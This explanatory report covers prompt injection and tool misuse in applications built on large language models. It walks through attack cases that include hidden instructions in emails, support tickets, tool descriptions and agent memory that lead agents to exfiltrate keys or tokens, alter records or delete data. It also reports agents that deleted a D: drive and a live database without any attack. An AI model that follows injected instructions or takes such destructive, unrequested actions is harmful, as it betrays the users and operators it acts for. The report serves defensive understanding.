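# Prompt injection and tool misuse in applications built on large language models: how common the flaws, attacks and incidents are

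## What are prompt injection and tool misuse?

Prompt injection is input that makes a large language model (LLM) follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Tool misuse occurs when software built on an LLM does harm with a function it has permission to use, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Injected instructions often cause tool misuse, so the two tend to appear in the same reports, but each can happen without the other.

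An LLM is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one through an LLM application, which is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the output. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants are all LLM applications. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the newest message, which came from a stranger. The message contains a few lines meant for the assistant rather than the user, perhaps hidden in white letters on a white background.

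### How an application assembles its text

The model does not receive the email as a separate object. The application first builds one long text, the prompt, and the email is a stretch of it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists what goes into a prompt in a working product. For the email assistant the parts would look roughly like this:

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | In the email assistant |
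|---|---|---|
| System message | The developer | Standing orders about length and tone |
| Tool definitions | The developer or an outside supplier | Descriptions of the functions for reading the mailbox |
| Earlier turns of the chat | The user and the model | Previous questions and answers |
| Current request | The user | A request to summarise the newest message |
| Fetched content | Anyone at all | The stranger's email |

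Fetching documents or records and adding them to the prompt in this way is called retrieval. The application then converts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. David C traces the whole problem to this step in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The model has no separate categories for data and instructions. A developer can label the email as untrusted, but the label is just more text in the same sequence.

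Models can still be trained to favor some instructions over others. In April 2024 researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed training models to rank the developer's rules above the user's request, and both above text from third parties. Rijo points out that such training makes the wrong response less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) covers a June 2026 talk in which Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, made the same point about privileges. An operating system can refuse a command because the wrong account issued it, but an LLM has no reliable way to refuse a sentence on the grounds that it came from a web page and not from the developer.

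Fogel contributes to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Prompt injection ranks first on its list for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the August 2026 edition defines it as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether the input comes from a malicious person or a legitimate user. This definition is slightly wider than the one at the start of this section because it includes accidents and changes of behaviour that involve no instruction. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the same edition, adds that the input need not be visible on the screen or even readable by a human, and that images and audio tracks count.

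### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection was reported shortly before it was named. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, were open to a "prompt-injection attack". Willison has since credited that user with coining the term.

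The attack became widely known in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line inside a passage for translation made GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison independently proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He argued that Goodside had found a security flaw, because companies were already selling products that added a customer's text to their own prompts.

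Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the user types the injection into the application. The user is usually trying to get around a content rule or extract the system message, and the risk is mostly to the developer.

Indirect prompt injection puts the instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the application later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the one talking to the model. But when an application retrieves outside content, an attacker who never uses it can leave text where it is likely to fetch it, and the victim is an ordinary user. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion engines, and applications they built for the purpose. Bing Chat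 could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected its answers even when the user could not see them.

Greshake and colleagues classified injections by how the text reaches the application. An attacker can plant text on a public page or in a code repository and wait for an application to retrieve it, or can send it in an email to someone whose assistant will process it. Email particularly worried them because a program that both reads and sends mail could pass an injection on to the next mailbox, much as a computer worm spreads. They also described a case between direct and indirect injection, in which a web page secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes the outsider's text into a chatbot along with the rest.

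In their central comparison, they argued that once an application acts on retrieved text, processing a stranger's document is like running a stranger's code. The attacker needs little of the skill that earlier attacks on machine-learning systems required, and almost no knowledge of the model.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a much older flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds an SQL command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or erase the entire database. Willison saw developers building GPT-3 prompts the same way, by joining strings.

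Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database engine never treats that text as part of the command, whatever it contains.

Willison at first hoped the same fix would work in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for the material to work on. One of OpenAI's models already offered two such fields, but text in the material field could still override the instructions. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post calling the fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of LLMs. Just four days after publishing that post, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, had already quoted another programmer's explanation that SQL injection results from a syntax mistake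 and can be removed by correcting it, whereas plain language has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that a filter stopping 99% of attacks would not be enough, because attackers can keep rewording until something gets through.

The NCSC article goes further and calls the comparison dangerous. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that experienced web-security specialists heard the word "injection" and assumed they knew the problem. People who assume this will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and may buy a product that claims to be one. He prefers to call the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classic cases, but he argues that nobody can fully fix this one. He therefore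 advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong party, and to consider how much harm that could do. At worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, which have made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their software.

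Willison and the NCSC disagree less than the article's title suggests. Both think the two flaws arise in the same way and that the fix for the older one does not work for the newer one. If nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee that an injection will fail, but this doesn't show that injections usually succeed or that many people attempt them. The success rate and the number of attempts have to be measured, and they depend on the model, the application and the attacker.

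### Tools, agents and excessive agency

A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query, a web request or sending an email. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result is added to the prompt as more text. An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses and calls tools over several steps, with the result of each call affecting the next. Many applications connect models to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol.

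Tools change what an injection can achieve. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an email assistant whose developer wants it to summarize messages, which requires only reading them, but picks a ready-made mail extension that can also send email. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Sending private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. An attack that needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the application is called a zero-click attack.

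OWASP calls this design fault excessive agency, which means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In the mail example, all three were excessive. The extension had a send function that nobody needed, the assistant's login to the mail service allowed more than reading, and no human had to approve outgoing messages. Fixing any one of these could have prevented the theft, even if the email had still manipulated the model.

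Tool misuse has its own entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", in a separate list for agents that OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 specialists. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises it as misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. Chaining means combining tool calls, which can cause harm even when each call is routine. For example, an agent could read a confidential file and then send its contents to an outsider by email.

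Tool misuse is something an application does, and it is often confused with excessive agency, which is a property of how the application was built. *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a training course from the security company Snyk, points out that misuse can occur even when an agent stays within its permissions. For example, an assistant that answers mail needs permission to send it, so that permission isn't excessive, but the assistant can still send the wrong file to the wrong person.

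OWASP makes a similar distinction between its two lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agent list covers the model as an actor that can call tools and keep memory between sessions. Many real cases fall under both. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* describes the common sequence, in which prompt injection leads to tool misuse.

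### Misuse without an attacker, injection without tools

That sequence is common, but tools can also be misused without an injection. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* reports that in December 2025 a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and it deleted everything on the computer's D: drive. No injection was involved. The assistant misread a routine request and had the permissions to act on its mistake. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Both accounts come from firms that sell security products, but OWASP itself lists a poorly performing model and a harmless but badly written prompt among the triggers for excessive agency.

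Injection without tools is just as easy to find. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model calls no function and only writes a verdict, but a person relies on it, and the wrong candidate may get the interview.

An early public case of this kind began in September 2022, when a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to write a threat against the US president and accuse a senator of being a serial killer. The model produced only text, which the bot published under the company's name. The AI Incident Database includes *Report 2093* in its entry for the episode, Incident 352.

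### Flaws, attempts, successes and incidents

Reports on prompt injection and tool misuse use words like "attack" and "vulnerability" loosely, which matters when people count cases. Four different things can happen to the email assistant.

Suppose a researcher tests an email assistant and finds that a message from outside can make it forward private mail. This is a flaw, meaning a weakness that someone could exploit. It may get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, even if no criminal ever learns of it.

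If a criminal sends ten thousand people an email with hidden instructions for AI assistants, each email counts as an attempt, even if most recipients have no assistant or have one that ignores the text.

In some mailboxes, the assistant follows the instructions in the email, and the attempt succeeds. Researchers also carry out injections deliberately and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. A successful injection against an invented mailbox in a laboratory does not harm anyone.

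An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred, as when an attacker obtains someone's real correspondence. Some incidents, such as the deletion of the D: drive, don't begin with an attempted attack.

These counts have different denominators, so simple arithmetic can't convert one into another. Flaw rates are a share of the applications tested, attempt rates a share of the pages or messages examined, and success rates a share of the tries in one experiment. Incident counts often have no denominator and include only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to make public. The labels are also unreliable. OWASP's 2026 edition drew on 7,714 "incidents", which Respan notes came from public vulnerability databases as well as a database of AI harms. Vulnerability databases record flaws, so some of those incidents may be weaknesses that nobody ever exploited.

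## How do connections to tools and databases open an application to attack?

An injected instruction can do only what the application's connections allow. The same line hidden in an email can spoil a summary in one product and move money in another, depending on the software around the model.

### From text to action

The order of an agent's tool calls is set as the agent runs, not in advance by a programmer. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, the order depends on what the model has read so far, including any text from strangers.

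The model has no permissions of its own, so the software that carries out its tool calls attaches a credential, such as a password or access key. Products differ in whose credential they use. An email assistant usually logs in as its user. A coding agent typically runs on a developer's computer and can open any file the developer can. A customer-service chatbot may use a single database account for every customer. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that an agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges. That is true of the email assistant and the coding agent, but the chatbot's shared account may have much broader access than any one customer.

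*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows one email all the way to a payment:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The user's permission applies, and it covers only reading.
2. The agent opens a message that contains injected text. It is still using the user's permission to read. The sender needed nothing except the address.
3. The text asks for a payment, which the sender has no right to make and the user never requested.
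4. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance. The read-only limit does not go with it.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The access in use is now the finance agent's.
6. The payment service checks the credential, which is genuine. It can't tell that a stranger's email caused the request.

Each login in this chain is valid, but nobody checked whether the person behind the request had the authority to make it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, adds that excessive agency, including permissions that last longer than the task, makes the damage worse.

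### The confused deputy

The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy" adapts the term in the title of Hardy's 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. The article tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory that held the billing records, so the staff gave it permission to write there. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the customer's, so the compiler was able to overwrite the billing file.

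Hardy argued that the compiler should have used its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging notes, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which to use. He wanted customers to give the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name. A capability both identifies a file and grants access to it, so a customer without access to the billing records would have had no capability for them to give.

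*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three ways an LLM agent differs from the compiler. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Authority is spread over users, operators, other agents and outside services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command. This last difference makes Hardy's solution hard to apply to agents. An engineer could attach the customer's permission to the file name because the compiler received it in a known place, but an injected instruction can appear anywhere in the text of an email.

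Writers on agent security define the confused deputy in two ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that it has permission to access but the user does not. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, looks it up. The remedy is to check the employee's permission before the agent acts.

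Comparing the agent's permissions with the user's will catch an employee snooping through the agent, but it will miss a stranger whose text arrives through a legitimate user's inbox. The mailbox's owner and the assistant are both allowed to read the mail, so an injection that makes the assistant forward it falls outside the strict definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only the few things the stranger could do.

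### Databases queried in plain language

Many applications let people query a database in ordinary language. An outsider can type into the question box, and often into forms that save to the database. The model can access whatever its database account can.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested database-connected applications built with LangChain, a popular programming library. For each question, LangChain prompts the model to write an SQL query, runs the query, and returns the results to the model, which turns them into an answer. The researchers built a job-advertisement site this way, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The site's database account could run any command on any table. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times.

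With the library's standard instructions, a visitor could delete a table, change another person's details or list the entire user table just by asking, and every attempt succeeded. The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule forbade any change to the database. It stopped a crude attempt, but a more elaborate message got past it in all 30 runs. Another rule told the model to return only the current user's records, but a false claim about who was asking got past it every time.

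In the indirect attacks, the attacker stored text in the description field of a job advertisement. When another user asked about vacancies, the query fetched this text, which led the model to answer that there were no jobs. This worked every time when the application ran one query per question, and 60% of the time when an agent could run several. But the agent version allowed a worse attack. When someone asked an ordinary question about vacancies, the agent replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the original question and left out the malicious advertisement, so the person asking saw nothing odd.

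Pedro and colleagues tested six more models with the attacks that had to get past prompt rules. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, but only the hidden change of address failed on it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the update. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to the models detecting an attack.

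These are 2023 models, and the database account was deliberately unrestricted, which left the model as the only safeguard. A read-only account would have blocked every attack that changed or deleted data, whatever the model wrote. It would not have stopped attackers from reading other people's records or prevented the false answer about vacancies. Read-only restrictions can also fail. Datadog Security Labs examined the reference MCP server that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published for PostgreSQL databases. The server was supposed to be read-only, but a flaw let callers execute arbitrary SQL.

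### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 a team at General Analysis showed how text in a support ticket could draw private records out of a database. The database ran on Supabase, a service that many small developers use, and the developer in the scenario connected to it through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a security vendor's account, describe the set-up. It involved three parties with very different permissions:

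| Party | Permission |
|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | Create support tickets and messages of their own |
| Support worker | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent, in the code editor Cursor | Run any SQL on any table |

The customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later the developer asks Cursor to show the latest tickets. The agent reads the instructions along with the complaint, opens a private table of access tokens, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer refreshes the page and reads the tokens. The attack relied on the agent's access to the table, which neither the customer nor the support worker had.

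Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) disputed some of the coverage. It said no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, so this was a flaw shown in a test and not an incident, although Pomerium's web address includes the words "data leak". It also denied that MCP bypasses the database's row-level rules, which limit each user to certain rows, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran at a higher privilege. The rules were still enforced but did not apply to the agent, so they did not protect the customer's tokens in the ticket.

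Willison pointed out that a read-only connection would have stopped the agent from passing data to the attacker, which it did by writing to the ticket. Supabase now recommends read-only mode as the default, but has also written that prompt injection remains its main concern in that mode. A read-only agent can still fetch private rows and print them, and whether it can send them elsewhere depends on its other tools. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and found that this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

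### Documents, mail and calendars

Retrieval gives outsiders a similar opening when they can add to the collection an application searches, such as the public web, a shared drive, product reviews or a folder of CVs. The model can read whatever the search retrieves, which in a workplace assistant often includes both internal files and messages from outside. The EchoLeak flaw arose in one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The likely harm is a wrong answer if the application can only answer questions, but an attacker can try to steal the files if the application can also send data out.

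An attack by email takes even less preparation, because anyone with the address can send the assistant text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a message that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them. The assistant would need only the owner's ordinary permission to forward and delete mail. The attacker could use the reset links to get into the owner's accounts with other companies, and the deletion would remove the evidence.

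A stranger can also send a calendar invitation, and an assistant may read its title and description when the user asks about the day ahead. The assistant can usually see the user's other appointments and may be able to change or cancel them.

### Browsers and coding agents

A browser agent reads pages that anyone may have written. It may also share the user's browser sessions, which gives it access to every site where the user is logged in. To the user's bank or employer, the agent's requests appear to come from the logged-in user.

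A coding agent can run commands, and it reads code repositories, bug reports and documentation, much of it from people the developer doesn't know. Willison (2026) quotes advice to keep home directories, SSH keys (files that log a developer in to other computers) and cloud credentials away from such agents, which can otherwise reach them. Some products, such as Google's Antigravity, combine a coding agent with a browser. Willison (2025) reported that in November 2025 Google listed data theft and code execution through injections in its browser agent as "known issues".

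*ASTELD* (2026) describes an extreme case in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The model reads web pages and email in the same security domain as the software that executes its tool calls, with no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can access) between them. That software has full system privileges, so an attacker who injects instructions could read private files, install software or change system settings.

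Attacks on coding agents don't always involve an injection. Willison's 2026 post describes a case where a safety filter let Claude start a malware process and then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it. A reader objected that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. Willison agreed and called the case a "confused environment attack" instead.

### Tool descriptions from MCP servers

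An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the application puts these descriptions in the prompt. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to the prompt before the user asks for anything.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) reported two experiments with Cursor. In one, the company built a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra input. Cursor read the user's SSH key and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other services, and sent both to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box did not show the full input, so the user could not see that it included a key.

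In the other experiment, the company connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one whose only tool added numbers. The addition tool's description included instructions about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool did not have to run, because its description was already in the prompt. Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change its descriptions after the user has approved them.

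The operator of the malicious server had no right to access the user's files or outgoing mail, but Cursor could access both on the user's behalf. Invariant Labs sells security software for agents, so it had an interest in the finding, but its report includes enough detail for others to check it. *LLM agents security duality* mentions that altered tool documentation can also steer an agent towards picking a malicious tool over a legitimate one.

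Skills are another kind of add-on, packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a task. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle malicious third-party skills, sorts the possible effects into 16 categories. These include stealing data, inventing search results or market data that the agent presents as real, tampering with configuration files that later sessions rely on, and signing the agent up to take continuing orders from an outside server.

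### Persistent memory

Some agents save notes between sessions and add them to later prompts. An outsider who gets a line into those notes can affect a conversation weeks later. In OpenClaw the notes are ordinary files that the agent can edit, so an injection could write itself into them and survive a restart, according to *ASTELD*.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on memory that begins without the model reading anything malicious. The victim visits a web page that makes their browser send a forged request to the AI service's memory store. Because the victim is logged in, the service accepts the request and saves a false payment address. When the victim later asks for payment details, the model retrieves the address and repeats it. The saved text can be a false fact rather than an instruction, in which case the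 attack is not prompt injection as defined here, although the victim loses the same money.

### Output that software displays or runs

An application without tools may still leak private data when it displays the model's answer. Many chat windows display images from the web. If the model writes an image address containing private data, the user's browser will request that address and send the data to whoever runs the site. Willison lists image loading, clickable links and any tool that can make a web request as ways to get data out.

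Other applications treat the model's answer as code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a 2024 report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The site displayed the model's output as live web-page code, so an injection could make the model produce a script that ran in the user's browser with access to the user's login token. They also cite work by Fengyu Liu and colleagues on an application that passed the model's answer to a template engine, the software that fills in the blanks of a web page. The engine executed commands in the answer with the server's permissions.

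### Old flaws at the end of the path

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian draw a general lesson from cases like these. The model usually does not create the flaw. It carries an attacker's influence to a flaw of a kind that web developers have known for years. They go through eight kinds, five with documented examples and three that they constructed by analogy:

| Old flaw | What reaches the vulnerable software | Basis |
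|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A harmful database query | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | A script that runs in a user's browser | Documented |
| Template injection | Template code that runs on the server | Documented |
| Command injection | Extra text in an operating-system command | Documented |
| Missing access check | The number of someone else's record | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A forged request that writes to an agent's memory | Constructed |
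| XML external entity injection | A document that makes a server open its own files | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | An internal web address | Constructed, then tested |

The clearest documented case is a missing access check. A shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. Sumit Shah, who found the flaw, wrote in November 2025 that the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses and that the order numbers were easy to guess. An ordinary web form using the same lookup would have leaked the same data.

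Researchers at Snyk found that an MCP server for Amazon's cloud would run extra commands added to its input. This flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-5277, is command injection, an old kind of vulnerability. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't contact them directly. But an outsider can reach the server through the developer's coding assistant by putting a command in a file in a code repository. If the assistant reads the file, its next call to the server may include that command.

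Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-information site called TicketOracle for their experiment. Its assistant had one tool, which could fetch any web address. The site also had an administrative interface that required no login but accepted requests only from the same machine. The assistant ran on that machine, so an outsider could try to get it to send requests to the interface. In April 2026 they tested seven models, with ten tries for each attack.

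Without protective instructions, five of the seven models made at least some of the forbidden requests. Llama 3.3 made them in all 40 direct tries, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made none. Results for the other four were uneven. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss never disclosed the user records but carried out the deletion command in all ten tries, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also deleted every time. The researchers also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues. These failed on the newer models, but the researchers did not try to refine the techniques.

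They then gave the models a list of permitted addresses and told them to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. The indirect attack used a concert review containing hidden instructions, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. Successful injections of this kind fell from five in ten to none with GPT-oss, but rose from six in ten to ten with Llama 3.3. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the same protection helped one model and made the other worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had also rewritten the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had changed. The ten tries were also in a single conversation, so they were not independent. The Llama result still shows that a list in the prompt doesn't reliably block attacks when the model itself has to enforce it.

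Their general claim holds for the order lookup and the cloud server, where an engineer can repair the faulty component without changing the model. It fits database queries less well because, as they acknowledge, parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the structure of the query and not just a value within it. It is then hard to identify a faulty component other than an account with too many permissions. The claim doesn't fit forwarded email or the Supabase ticket at all, because these are confused-deputy cases in which every component works as designed. Mail servers are supposed to send mail, and Pomerium says the agent in the Supabase demonstration violated no database permissions.

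### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to tell whether an application is open to data theft. An agent is at risk if it has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker

Each of the three capabilities is fairly harmless alone, and people often acquire them separately. A user who installs one MCP server for company files, another for reading the web and a third for sending messages has assembled the trifecta, even though no single supplier provided all of it. One server can also combine all three. GitHub's could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind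 of theft since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, which did not make the model any less susceptible.

An attacker can extract private data through the conversation itself. In the chatbot that leaked customers' addresses, the attacker typed the question and read the reply. A public chatbot with access to private records therefore has all three parts of the trifecta even if it can't send email or open a web page.

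The trifecta is a test for theft, however, and several of the harms above need only part of it:

| Harm | Parts of the trifecta needed | What else it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of private data | All three | Nothing | The Supabase demonstration |
| Deletion | Untrusted content | Permission to delete | TicketOracle's user accounts |
| Altered records | Untrusted content | Permission to write | The changed email address in the job site |
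| False answer | Untrusted content | Someone who relies on it | The job site with "no" vacancies |
| Accidental deletion | None | Permission to delete | The erased D: drive |

An application that prevents data theft can therefore still be vulnerable to attackers who want to damage it. Blocking the channel through which data leaves would not have prevented the account deletions in TicketOracle, where some of the attacks returned no information to the attacker.

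Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, widens the test to cover some of these harms. It recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (which includes deleting and editing) or communicate externally. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can erase a company's main database would break this rule even if it couldn't send anything out.

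Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs it permits. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even if nothing it touches is private or sensitive. The objection doesn't refute Meta's rule, which aims only to prevent the most severe consequences, but a developer who takes "at most two" to mean "safe" will be wrong about that pair. An attacker needs even less to cause a false answer, as with the recruiter's CV-scoring program.

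## How many applications are connected, and how many have been found vulnerable?

An application's exposure depends on what it can read and do. The main official surveys record whether businesses use AI at all, but not these capabilities, so they give only a rough upper limit on how many businesses have a connected application. A survey of workers and several counts of MCP servers help narrow the estimate.

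### Business surveys

The largest of these surveys is the U.S. Census Bureau's, which asks roughly 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a rotating panel of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. It had risen to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

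The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the U.S. Census Bureau words the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the answers before and after the change. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. By October 2026, 40.7% said yes. An executive order has since made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which could shift the answers again.

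Only about one business in ten responds to the survey, but that still produced 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used those responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to study what workers do with generative AI. The most common uses were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A worker can do all of these by pasting text into a chatbot that has no access to company systems. The working paper version also weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%.

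In June 2026, 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI and 18% used large language models, according to the Office for National Statistics. Only a tenth of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively. Company surveys can miss what staff do on their own. In a separate survey, 55% of British employees said they used AI for work or education.

*AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered agentic AI, which is closer to tool use. It ran between February and May 2025. Technopolis Group, one of the contractors, reports that 16% of the businesses used AI and that 85% of those used text tools. According to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the study, 7% of the adopters used agentic AI, or about 1% of all the businesses surveyed. The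 figure is more than 18 months old, and it could miss ordinary assistants with access to a mailbox, which respondents might well have called text tools.

Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Office for National Statistics attributes such gaps partly to who answers. An executive asked about the whole firm will say yes if anyone there uses any kind of AI, while other surveys ask about particular functions or individual workers. Surveys that include more large firms also get higher figures. In the European Union, one-fifth of businesses use AI, according to the official estimate from the statistics agency Eurostat (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

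| Source | Businesses covered | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US employers outside farming | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, from Willison | US firms with 250 or more staff | To October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Office for National Statistics | UK, 10 or more staff | June 2026 | 35% (language models 18%) |
| Eurostat, from The Brussels Times | EU, 10 or more staff | 2025 | 20% (analysis of written language 11.8%) |
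| DSIT, from Technopolis Group | UK businesses | February–May 2025 | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, German and Australian firms | Published February 2026 | 69% |

### What workers have connected

The most direct evidence on connections comes from Okta, which has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells software that controls who and what can log in to a company's systems, including a version for AI agents. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a research firm surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March 2026. The firm asked the workers whether they had ever given an AI tool or agent permission to access any of a list of systems.

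Fintech News Singapore's *Rapid AI Adoption Outpaces Security Policies in Enterprises* gives the share for four of these systems, and Washinmura's *Okta Report Reveals Structural Governance Failure in AI Tool Usage* (2026) adds the figure for customer databases:

| System | Workers who had granted access |
|---|---|
| Files or cloud storage | 38.4% |
| Email inbox | 37.6% |
| Collaboration tools | 37.4% |
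| Calendar | 30.7% |
| Customer database | 26% |

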